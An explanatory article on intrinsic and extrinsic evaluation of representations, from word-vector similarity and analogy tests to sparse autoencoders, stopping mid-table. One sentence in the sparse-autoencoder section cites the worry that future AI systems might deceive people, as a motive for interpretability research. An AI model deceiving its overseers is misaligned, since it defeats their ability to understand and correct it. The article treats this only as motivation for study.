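# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of learned representations: from word vectors to sparse autoencoders

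## What the two kinds of evaluation measure

Machine-learning systems handle words, sentences and images as vectors, or lists of numbers. A vector that stands for a token (a word or a fragment of one) or a whole input is called a representation. Training produces representations without anyone choosing what each number should mean, so someone has to check their quality afterwards. Intrinsic evaluation scores a representation by its own properties, while extrinsic evaluation uses the representation in a task and scores performance on that task.

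People usually need a score because they have trained several versions of a representation, with different methods or settings, and want to keep one. The direct test would be to build every application on every version, but few people have the resources. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) points out that retraining the systems that use word representations is often resource-intensive, and *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) says that a proper extrinsic evaluation is often out of reach for an academic lab. So people look for a score that is easier to compute. Researchers have had to ask whether choosing by such a score leads to the right version, first for word vectors in the 2010s and then for sparse autoencoders in the 2020s.

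### Word vectors

A word vector (or word embedding) is a single fixed vector for each word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings keep similar company. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with counts from Wikipedia of how often three context words turn up near a target word:

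| Target word | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is already a (very short) word vector. The usual way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions. Dividing by the two lengths keeps frequent words, which have bigger counts everywhere, from seeming similar to almost anything. Cosine runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. In the table, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of .996, while "cherry" and "information" have .018.

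Vectors of raw counts have one position for every word in the vocabulary, and most positions are zero. Methods such as word2vec, a software package from 2013, learn much shorter vectors of 50 to 1000 numbers. One of its algorithms trains a classifier to distinguish words that occur near a target word from words drawn at random. Each training step moves "apricot" a little closer to "jam" and a little further from a random word such as "Tolstoy". After training, the classifier's weights are kept as the word vectors and its predictions are discarded. The individual numbers in these vectors have no clear meaning, so there is little to inspect besides how the vectors lie relative to one another.

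### Sparse autoencoders

A large language model starts with one fixed vector per token, then computes new vectors, called activations, for each token in its context, layer by layer. Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space.

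A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder (the left-hand equation) turns it into a longer list of coefficients $h$, and ReLU replaces every negative coefficient with zero. Each position in $h$ is a latent, one unit of the dictionary, which is active on some inputs and zero on the rest. The decoder (the right-hand equation) multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of $W_D$, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

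$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the coefficients sparser but the reconstruction worse. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 50 rebuilds a typical activation from about 50 of its 65,000 directions.

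Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small open language models and looked at what the latents responded to. One was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations lowered the predicted score for "s" more than for any other next token, as one would expect if the model used that direction to complete words like "let's". The latent did not cover all apostrophes, and separate latents handled those in "we'll" and "don't".

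Part of the motive for this work is AI safety. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies deploy systems whose reasons for acting nobody understands, and that future systems might deceive people, so a way to look inside them would be valuable. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers have to compare SAEs by substitute scores. Chanin (2026) warns in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that if those scores rank SAEs badly, researchers will put effort into changes that only look like improvements.

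### Scoring the part or scoring the whole

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) traces the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to work by Galliers and Spärck Jones in 1993. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, illustrate them with a search engine. One component breaks sentences into subject, relation and object, so that a question about who patented the light bulb can match a document about "Edison's patent". An intrinsic evaluation compares the component's output with an answer key for a set of test sentences. In an extrinsic evaluation, the engineer swaps the component for another and measures whether the search results improve.

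Intrinsic evaluation of word vectors consists mainly of similarity and analogy tests, which compare the geometry of the vectors with human judgements about words. In extrinsic evaluation, researchers feed the vectors into a downstream task, one that takes the representation as its input, such as tagging parts of speech or classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For SAEs, L0 and reconstruction error are intrinsic measures, while extrinsic evaluation involves using the latents for a task such as finding a concept in a text or making a model forget a subject.

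The line between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation is not sharp. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained to read a labelled concept from a representation. If a probe can tell positive from negative reviews using one SAE latent, the SAE has isolated something close to sentiment. A probe has the form of an extrinsic test, since it is a small application with its own accuracy. But often nobody wants the classifier for its own sake, and Karvonen and colleagues describe the probing they do on a handful of latents as diagnostic. Extrinsic tests also vary in how close they are to what people care about. Resnik and Lin move from the search engine's test questions to laboratory trials with real users, then to observing the deployed product, and treat each step as closer. Accuracy on a public set of film reviews falls near the start of that sequence.

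A task score depends on both the representation and the task model, so a representation may score badly only because it suits that particular model poorly. The 2022 thesis gives this as a reason to prefer intrinsic tests when the aim is to understand what the vectors contain.

### Three claims behind one number

Someone who reports an intrinsic score may be making any of three claims, and papers slide between them easily.

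The most modest claim is a property claim, which is that the score describes some feature of the representation. For example, an SAE has an L0 of 50, or a set of vectors puts words close together when people judge them similar. No task result can refute a property claim, because the claim is not about tasks. Such facts can be worth knowing for their own sake. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (2016) argues that if embedding A beats embedding B on a task, the result does not explain why, and that only examining their properties will.

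A ranking claim is the stronger claim that the score orders a set of representations roughly as performance on a given task would, so that choosing by the score works about as well as running the task. A score used this way is a proxy metric, an easily computed substitute for the quality one cares about. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation* treats this role as the main purpose of intrinsic evaluation and places little value on an intrinsic score that doesn't fill it.

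The quality claim is that the score measures how good the representation is in general. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, observed that researchers used the total on a word test as "an absolute measure of quality". *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation* starts with the aim of understanding the properties of embeddings and, within a few lines, shifts to analysing their "generic quality". People also make this claim from extrinsic scores. Schnabel and colleagues point out that those who report a single task result tend to assume one ranking of quality that holds for every task. Their own test of six kinds of word vector on two tasks contradicted this assumption, because the vectors that did best on one task were not the best on the other.

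An SAE's intrinsic scores can be accurate and very good even when the SAE is useless. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1, which could keep a separate latent for every activation it meets, reconstruct each one perfectly, and explain nothing. "General quality" may not be a single property for SAEs either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, splits it into whether the SAE recovers the target structure, whether descriptions of its latents predict when they are active, whether the latents take part in the computation the model actually performs, and whether they help with a stated task. An SAE can do well on some of these and fail on others. For instance, a latent may work well for controlling a model even though the explanation of how the model uses it is wrong.

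### Rank correlation, and what it is computed over

Of these claims, only the ranking claim can be settled by correlating a score with task results. A property claim needs no task, and for the quality claim there is no column of "true quality" figures to put beside the score. The usual statistic is Spearman's rho, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two scores put the same items in the same order. Take $n$ representations, rank them by the intrinsic score, rank them again by task performance, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of representation $i$. If there are no ties,

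$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

(With ties, one computes the ordinary Pearson correlation on the ranks instead.)

Suppose a proxy ranks five SAEs in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the task ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four of them are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Even a rho this high would occur by chance about once in fifteen tries, because 8 of the 120 possible orders of five items give 0.8 or more. If the task order is instead B, C, D, E, A, rho drops to 0, although the proxy still has B, C, D and E in the right relative order. Anyone who chose the SAE with the top proxy score would then have the worst one for the task. Someone choosing one SAE cares mostly about the top of the list, and rho gives the top no special weight.

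The items in the formula are representations, such as sets of word vectors. They are easy to confuse with the items in a word similarity test, which also uses a correlation, often Spearman's, but across pairs of words. In that test, a researcher takes a few hundred pairs, such as "plane" and "car", and correlates their cosines with human ratings. The resulting number is the intrinsic score for one set of vectors, and it doesn't measure how well the vectors work on any task. To test the ranking claim, the researcher has to compute intrinsic scores for many sets of vectors and correlate them with the sets' task scores. So a test with hundreds of word pairs may still leave $n$ at six, as it would for the six methods that Schnabel and colleagues compared. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applies the formula in the same way to 30 AI coding agents, ranked before and after a benchmark's tests were made stricter,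 and gets a rho of 0.79.

### Validity and reliability

A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) borrows these concepts from the theory of educational testing and ties them to two kinds of error. Random errors reduce reliability but cancel out over many repetitions, while systematic errors reduce validity and persist however often the test is repeated.

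L0 is perfectly reliable, because anyone who counts active latents on the same SAE and the same text gets the same figure. It is also a valid measure of sparsity by definition. Whether it is a valid measure of how well people can understand the latents is an open question that recounting can't settle. Chanin makes the general point for SAE benchmarks that any repeatable function of the latents, even an arbitrary one, would pass a reliability test. Xiao and colleagues, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, attach validity to the inference that someone draws from a score. A property claim based on L0 can therefore be sound even when a quality claim based on the same figure is not.

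Poor reliability also makes validity harder to test. Xiao and colleagues define a metric's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the systems; the rest is noise. The correlation between two scores then cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a proxy has a reliability of 0.81 and the task score has one of 0.64, even a proxy that tracked the task exactly would show a correlation of at most 0.72. (The bound is for Pearson's correlation, but noise scrambles ranks too.) A low correlation may therefore mean that the proxy is bad, or that the proxy is good but the task score is noisy.

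Under the same definition, a metric's reliability depends on which representations one compares. Suppose the metric's noise has a variance of 1. Its reliability is 9/10 for representations whose real scores vary widely, with a variance of 9. The same metric has a reliability of only 1/2 for near-identical representations whose real scores have a variance of 1. A score that easily separates good methods from terrible ones may therefore be close to useless for choosing between two versions of the same method, which is the choice that people who train these representations face most often.

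## How similarity and analogy tests came to judge word vectors

In 1965 Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough had people rate 65 pairs of nouns for similarity of meaning, to test the linguists' idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Pairs whose words occurred in more similar contexts got higher ratings. Researchers kept the list, wrote longer ones, and half a century later were using them to decide which word vectors were best. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues trace this history in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) and attribute the change of purpose to the lack of a standard extrinsic test.

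WordSim-353, one of the most popular lists, has 353 word pairs, each with an average human rating from 0 to 10. Money and cash get 9.15, lad and brother 4.46, and stock and jaguar 0.92. A set of vectors gets a high rank correlation if its cosines rank the pairs in nearly the same order as the human ratings. MEN, a list from 2012, has 3,000 pairs and uses comparisons instead of a 0-to-10 scale. Raters compare each pair with 50 others, and the pair's score is the number of times they judge it the more closely related.

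### Similar, or only related

People mean two different things when they call words similar. A cup is similar to a mug because they share a shape and a use, whereas it is only related to coffee, a drink that often appears with it. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) point out in *SimLex-999* that WordSim-353 rates coffee and cup at 6.8, higher than car and train. The raters were following their instructions, which defined the scale as "totally unrelated" to "VERY closely related". Word vectors that place coffee far from cup because the two are not similar therefore score lower on WordSim-353.

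Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first word a cue brought to mind, so all 900 are related to some degree, and added 99 unrelated pairs. The instructions contrasted similar pairs, such as cup and mug, with pairs that are only related, such as car and crash. 500 paid raters then used a slider to rate each pair they saw. Student and pupil scored 9.40, and leave and enter scored 1.38. To check that the instructions had made the difference, another 100 people rated the WordSim-353 pairs under the new wording. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Old and new ratings correlated at 0.73 on the pairs that earlier researchers had classed as similar, but at only 0.38 on those classed as merely related.

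Every model that Hill and colleagues compared across the three lists did worse on SimLex-999 than on the other two. This would be expected of vectors learned from words occurring together, since related but dissimilar words such as coffee and cup often do. The ranking of the models also changed, with one set of vectors doing well on WordSim-353 but coming last on SimLex-999. Which property is more useful depends on the task. Hill and colleagues suggest similarity for compiling thesauri and for machine translation, and relatedness for sorting texts by topic.

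They also thought that the older lists had become too easy. The best neural vectors had a reported correlation of 0.713 with the WordSim-353 ratings, while two human raters agreed with each other at only 0.611 on average. But researchers score vectors against the average of many people's ratings, which is much less noisy than one person's. A single rater reaches 0.756 against that average, so the vectors were still below human performance but had little room to improve. On SimLex-999, the models scored between 0.098 and 0.414, while pairs of raters agreed at 0.67.

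### The offset rule

Analogy tests ask about relations between words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that a relation such as singular to plural has its own characteristic offset, meaning a roughly constant difference between the vectors of the two words. For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", one can then take the step from a to b, start it from c instead, and look for the nearest word:

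$$d=\underset{x\notin\{a,b,c\}}{\arg\max}\;\cos(x,\;b-a+c)$$

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, illustrate the rule by asking which word stands to "small" as "biggest" stands to "big". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but invented vectors of three numbers are enough to follow the steps. Let big be (4, 1, 0), biggest (4, 1, 1) and small (1, 4, 0). Subtracting big from biggest gives the offset (0, 0, 1). Adding small gives the target (1, 4, 1). The last step is to compute the cosine between the target and every word in the vocabulary, which here has five words:

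| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| small | (1, 4, 0) | .97 |
| smallest | (1, 4, 3) | .92 |
| tallest | (3, 1, 3) | .54 |
| biggest | (4, 1, 1) | .50 |
| big | (4, 1, 0) | .46 |

The nearest word is "small" itself, which is no answer at all. The rule therefore bars the three question words, and "smallest" wins.

When all vectors have length 1, as they usually do in these tests, the rule amounts to maximising cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c), so an analogy question combines three similarity comparisons. A common variant multiplies the two positive terms and divides by the negative one, so that a single large cosine can't determine the answer.

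The test set that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues published has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. They call 8,869 of them semantic (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and 10,675 syntactic (walking is to walked as swimming is to swam). They made the questions by combining word pairs from short lists, so 68 pairs of American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer must match the expected word exactly, so even a synonym is marked wrong. They believed, but had not yet shown, that word vectors with higher accuracy on the test would be more useful in certain applications. Later the same year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) used the test to choose between training methods. Training vectors to distinguish a word's real neighbours from random words gave higher accuracy than a rival procedure, and skipping many occurrences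 of very common words raised accuracy further.

### Why researchers relied on these tests

The obvious attraction of similarity and analogy tests was how little computation they required. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, scored 672 sets of vectors on eight such tests. An extrinsic study of that size would require training and tuning a tagger or a classifier thousands of times. Cosine scores also don't depend on the choice of a task model.

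People who publish general-purpose vectors often can't run the extrinsic test, because they don't know what others will use the vectors for. Hill and colleagues accept that usefulness in applications is the ultimate test, but argue that researchers also need a way to judge vectors before building them into a system.

The tests can also show what kind of information a method captures. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues compared the two word2vec algorithms, using the same training text and vector length for both. CBOW predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. CBOW correctly answered 24% of the semantic questions and 64% of the syntactic ones, while skip-gram correctly answered 55% and 59%. A review classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Hill and colleagues likewise found that vectors scored higher on SimLex-999 when trained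 on grammatically linked words instead of running text, with the largest gains on pairs where relatedness is misleading.

Schnabel and colleagues tested whether similarity ratings from old psychology experiments match how people judge the vectors themselves. They took 100 query words, showed people each word's neighbours in six sets of vectors, and asked which neighbour was most similar to the query. The six sets ranked in much the same order as on the existing lists of ratings, and by similar margins. This is decent evidence for a property claim, namely that these easily computed scores agree with human opinion about word meaning.

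### One winner on fourteen tests

In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) used tests of this kind to settle a dispute between two ways of building word vectors. Computational linguists had long built "count" vectors by reweighting, and often compressing, raw co-occurrence counts. The newer "predict" vectors, such as word2vec's, come from training a network. Baroni and colleagues specialized in count vectors, and they admit they had hoped the excitement about word2vec would prove to be hype.

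Baroni and colleagues made 36 sets of count vectors and 48 sets of predict vectors from the same 2.8 billion words of text. The 14 benchmarks included similarity ratings, multiple-choice synonym questions, sorting nouns into categories, judging how typical a noun is as the subject or object of a verb, and analogies. With the best settings for each benchmark, the predict vectors won on 13 and tied on the other. On a scale where 100 is perfect, they led by 75 to 62 on WordSim-353, 80 to 72 on MEN, 91 to 76 on synonyms and 68 to 49 on analogies. They were also less sensitive to bad settings, as the worst predict set scored 60 on WordSim-353 and the worst count set scored 16. The researchers called the result a "resounding victory" and recommended predict vectors for both theoretical and practical applications. None of the 14 benchmarks is a practical application, so their recommendation for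 practical use relied on other people's successes with the new vectors.

One result in the paper fits its verdict badly. An older set of predict vectors, by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, scored only 48 on WordSim-353, well below the good count vectors. Baroni and colleagues say they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used only that set to represent predict vectors. Prediction alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the newer predict vectors scored higher.

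Levy and colleagues found much of the rest. Count methods commonly store the pointwise mutual information of a word $w$ and a context word $c$, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Two of the three had shown earlier that skip-gram, at its optimum, reproduces nearly the same table. The dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals $\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$, where $k$ is the number of random words drawn for each real neighbour. If the two traditions extract almost the same information, large differences in score may come from implementation details.

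Word2vec has many such details, and the papers about it mention some only in passing. For instance, before drawing random words, it raises every word's count to the power 0.75. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, word2vec therefore draws the first only 1,000 times as often. The same smoothing works in the PMI formula. A rare context word has a tiny $P(c)$, which inflates its PMI with any word it appears beside, and smoothing reduces that effect. It raised the best accuracy of PMI vectors on one analogy test from .443 to .535.

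Levy and colleagues gave the count methods every refinement that would carry over and tuned all the methods alike. The best settings improved on plain ones by more than 6 points on average and by as much as 15.7. Those gains came from choosing settings on the test data itself, but choosing them on one half of each test and scoring the other half cost only about a point. Their results by this stricter procedure, for vectors trained on two words of context to either side, include the following (the analogy rows use the multiplying variant of the offset rule):

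| Test | PMI table | Compressed PMI table | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similar pairs | .732 | .772 | .789 |
| WordSim-353, related pairs | .699 | .671 | .675 |
| MEN | .744 | .777 | .773 |
| SimLex-999 | .382 | .425 | .433 |
| Analogies of Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues | .677 | .591 | .689 |
| Purely grammatical analogies | .535 | .468 | .644 |

No method is best on all the similarity tests. Skip-gram keeps a clear advantage only on the grammatical analogies, perhaps because it makes better use of function words.

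By this account, Baroni and colleagues had compared word2vec, with its well-chosen defaults, against count vectors that lacked the same refinements. They had also compressed the count table in the textbook way, which weights each dimension by how much of the table it accounts for. When Levy and colleagues left out that weighting, the average similarity score rose from .551 to .612.

The fourteen benchmark scores were still accurate. Someone who used word2vec with its recommended settings in 2014 would probably have got better vectors, by these measures, than someone who used a standard count toolkit. But the explanation for the scores was wrong, because a comparison between two packages had been mistaken for a comparison between two principles. Levy and colleagues, who corrected this mistake, used only similarity and analogy tests, so methods that score equally in their table could still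 differ in an application.

### Small lists, shared test data and words with two meanings

Faruqui and colleagues collected the known problems with similarity tests and concluded that the field could not keep relying on them. Several of these problems have at least partial solutions.

One problem is that papers rarely checked whether a difference between two scores was larger than chance. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.70 measured on 65 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.81. On 353 pairs the range is 0.64 to 0.75, and on 3,000 pairs it is 0.68 to 0.72. Two sets of vectors scored on the same pairs share some of this error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than these ranges suggest. In 2015 Pushpendre Rastogi, one of the paper's authors, and others had calculated how large a difference on each common list must be to be statistically significant,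 and found that published improvements on the small lists were smaller than that. Researchers can solve this problem by using longer lists and testing for significance.

The lists also have no separate portion for tuning, so anyone who adjusts a method to raise its WordSim-353 score is fitting it to the test. Splitting the lists is awkward because they average only 781 pairs. Some researchers tune on one list and report results on the others, and the half-and-half procedure of Levy and colleagues is another option. The one-point loss they found suggests that choosing settings on the test data inflates scores only slightly. It is weaker evidence about a slower kind of overfitting, in which researchers across the field keep the methods that happen to do well on the same few hundred pairs.

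The ratings are subjective, too, although the agreement on SimLex-999 shows that people can rate similarity fairly consistently if someone explains what it is. Faruqui and colleagues grant that separating similarity from relatedness helps, but observe that nobody has established which of them a word vector should capture. Schnabel and colleagues add that a rank correlation needs an order for all pairs, including ones people wouldn't naturally compare, so someone has to decide, for example, whether dog is more similar to cat than banana is to apple.

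Words with several meanings are harder to deal with. WordSim-353 rates "bank" and "money" at 8.5, which is right for the institution but wrong for the side of a river. Hill and colleagues argue that words can be rated without a sentence around them because the other word in the pair usually settles the meaning. A human rater who sees "money" thinks of the right kind of bank, but a cosine is computed from a single "bank" vector for both meanings. Eric Huang and colleagues had published a list in 2012 that gives each word in a sentence, but using it properly requires methods that learn several vectors per word, and the popular ones do not.

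### How much of an analogy score comes from the offset

In the worked example with "small" and "smallest", the offset was unnecessary. Among the words that are not in the question, the nearest to "small" is already "smallest", with a cosine of .81, so someone who ignored "big" and "biggest" would have answered correctly. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens with real vectors, using three sets that differed only in how many words of context they were trained on. One baseline returns the nearest neighbour of c and ignores a and b. Another ignores only a and returns the word nearest to b + c. The margins that Linzen reports imply these accuracies:

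| Words of context on each side | Offset rule | Nearest to c | Nearest to b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .53 | .11 | .12 |
| 5 | .60 | .24 | .31 |
| 10 | .58 | .25 | .32 |

The set with the lowest accuracy gains the most from using the full offset. For a researcher who wants vectors with consistent offsets, subtracting either baseline from the raw score would change which set to choose.

Some categories barely test the offset. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was right 70% of the time in the middle set, and even subtracting the offset from c instead of adding it gave 45%. Linzen also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if only offsets matter. Accuracy on American cities and their states fell from .69 to .17. Many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all be equal, which can explain that drop. But accuracy also fell from .90 to .53 on well-known capitals,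 where each city has its own country.

The offset rule still beat the baselines in every category, and the baselines account for at most about half of its accuracy, so real vectors do have some of the regularity that the test is meant to measure. Linzen proposes reporting the baseline scores beside the offset score, which takes almost no extra work.

The ban on answering with a word from the question is a separate problem. Linzen found that without it, the nearest word to the target is c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) lifted the ban for the full test set in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the accuracy of the offset rule fell from .74 to .21, and that of the multiplying variant from .75 to .47. Linzen grants that analogies traditionally have four different terms and that a person would also rule out the words in the question, but he argues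 that building the ban into the solver makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. Nissim and colleagues point out that the four terms aren't always different, since the past tense of "split" is "split" and the capital of Singapore is Singapore.

The ban did the most damage when people used analogies to look for prejudice in word vectors. A famous example is "he is to doctor as she is to nurse". The standard code cannot answer "doctor" because it is already in the query, but when Nissim and colleagues allowed that answer, the offset rule returned it. They have no doubt that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods also show, but they consider this kind of evidence worthless without a report of what the code excludes. They also describe a paper that reported a biased-looking answer even though the query had accidentally been run the wrong way round.

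Other work suggests that the offset idea itself has limits. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, showed that the offset rule and two more accurate methods all depend on how similar the vectors already are. They argued against offsets both as a model of linguistic relations and as a benchmark. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared offsets with human judgements of how alike two relations are, and found that offsets capture some kinds of relation better than others.

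A single total hides such differences between relations. It also gives geography a lot of weight, since by Linzen's counts 9,962 of the 19,544 questions in the test set of Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, just over half, concern countries and cities. The vectors trained on two words of context and those trained on ten have similar totals, but the two-word vectors are far better at verb endings (.70 against .44 for pairs like decrease and decreases) and the ten-word vectors are far better at American cities (.68 against .42). Reporting each category separately avoids both problems but leaves no single number to rank the vectors by.

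### Word frequency

The offset rule adds and subtracts cosines, so a fault in the cosine affects both similarity and analogy tests. Schnabel and colleagues found such a fault when they scaled every word's vector to the same length and trained a probe to tell frequent words from rare ones. The probe did better than chance on all six of their sets of vectors. On two sets, it was almost always right when the cutoff between rare and frequent words was 1,000 occurrences or fewer.

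They then listed the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each WordSim-353 word in one set of vectors. The nearer neighbours tended to be more common words, and the relationship followed a power law with an exponent of 0.17. A cosine therefore reflects how common two words are as well as what they mean. English alone does not explain this, since the two sets with the best intrinsic scores came from the same text but differed enormously in how much frequency information they contained. A method may thus gain or lose on a similarity test partly for reasons unrelated to meaning.

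Newer word lists, such as SimLex-999, sample words from different frequency bands. Faruqui and colleagues replied that this changes which words researchers test but doesn't change the cosine. Ways of rescaling distances to counter the effect of word frequency existed by 2016, but nobody had established whether they suit similarity tests. Faruqui and colleagues advised people to compare vectors on the task they plan to use them for until someone found a better intrinsic test. They gave the example of vectors trained for part-of-speech tagging, which may place "cat" close to "man" because both are nouns. That helps the tagger, but it would count as an error in a test of word meaning.

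## What happened when test scores were set against task performance

By 2015 researchers had ranked hundreds of sets of word vectors by similarity and analogy scores, with little evidence that the rankings held in applications. Over the next few years, several groups scored the same vectors on both word tests and application tasks, then compared the two rankings. Their results range from close agreement to almost complete reversal, sometimes for the same word test and the same task. Much of this variation comes from which vectors each group compared.

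### Six methods on two tasks

Schnabel and colleagues took an existing set of word vectors, by Collobert and Weston, and trained five more sets on a Wikipedia snapshot from about the same time. The five methods were CBOW, three that compress co-occurrence counts in different ways (GloVe, TSCCA and Hellinger PCA), and random projection, which multiplies the counts by a random matrix and involves no learning. They scored all six sets on the 14 tests that Baroni and colleagues had used.

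One of their two tasks was noun-phrase chunking, which means marking the groups of words that form a noun phrase. They added the vectors as extra features to a chunker that already worked without them. The other task was classifying 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They added up the vectors of the words in each review, weighted by how often each word occurred, and used the sum as the only input to a simple classifier. Both task scores are F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

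| Vectors | Average on 14 word tests | Chunking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 58.6 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 53.4 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 44.2 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| Collobert and Weston | 43.0 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 23.1 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 16.2 | 93.90 | 62.95 |
| No word vectors | – | 93.78 | 88.90 |

Random projection scores 42 points below CBOW on the word tests but 0.03 points below it on chunking. Across the six sets, the rank correlation between the average word-test score and the task score is 0.06 for chunking and 0.94 for sentiment.

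Both correlations are uncertain because the chunker scored 93.78 without any vectors, which left them little to improve, and all six results are within 0.22 points of one another. Much of their order, and so the low correlation, may be due to noise. The top of the order is more certain, since Collobert and Weston's vectors beat CBOW by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.012), although they trail it by more than 15 points on the word tests.

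The 0.94 for sentiment depends heavily on the two worst methods. Without Hellinger PCA and random projection, rho falls to 0.8 over four sets, and a value that high would occur by chance one time in six. The best three sets are within a point of each other. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) scored the same six sets on a new test, which uses the vectors to find the odd word out in a group. The test's Pearson correlation was above 0.97 with sentiment, but weak or absent with chunking. This is weak evidence that tests of meaning predict tasks about meaning, because the new test, though meant to concern meaning, agreed more closely with the grammatical analogy questions than with the semantic ones. With two very bad sets among six, many different tests would probably correlate well with sentiment.

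The last row of the table matters more to anyone who wants to classify reviews. A classifier that used plain word counts scored 88.90, 13 points more than the one that used the best vectors. It could learn a separate weight for every word, and 50,000 labelled reviews are probably enough to learn most of the useful weights, whereas the vector-based classifier had only 50 numbers for a whole review. An intrinsic score that ranked the six sets of vectors perfectly would not have shown that word counts worked better than all of them.

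Schnabel and colleagues concluded that people should compare vectors with a specific purpose in mind, such as linguistic insight or good performance on one task. They also argued against using task scores as a general measure, because different vectors did best on chunking and sentiment. For good results on a particular task, they recommended training the vectors for that task.

### Skip-gram at nine window sizes

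In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) trained skip-gram vectors on 3.8 billion words of English, varying only the window size. They used nine sizes, from 1 to 30 words on each side. They scored each set of vectors on eight similarity lists, then used it in a small neural network for three labelling tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (this time with all kinds of phrase) and named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations. The network's only inputs were the vectors for five words at a time and how each word was capitalised. They kept the vectors frozen while training the network so that differences between the sets would stand out.

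On MEN, the list of 3,000 pairs, scores mostly rise with window size. Chunking scores (on a test set called CoNLL 2000) fall at every step:

| Window | MEN | Rank | Chunking F1 | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .6708 | 9 | .9143 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | .6860 | 8 | .9070 | 2 | 36 |
| 4 | .7010 | 7 | .9058 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | .7040 | 6 | .9052 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | .7129 | 5 | .8982 | 5 | 0 |
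| 16 | .7222 | 4 | .8821 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | .7240 | 3 | .8761 | 7 | 16 |
| 25 | .7252 | 1 | .8694 | 8 | 49 |
| 30 | .7242 | 2 | .8604 | 9 | 49 |

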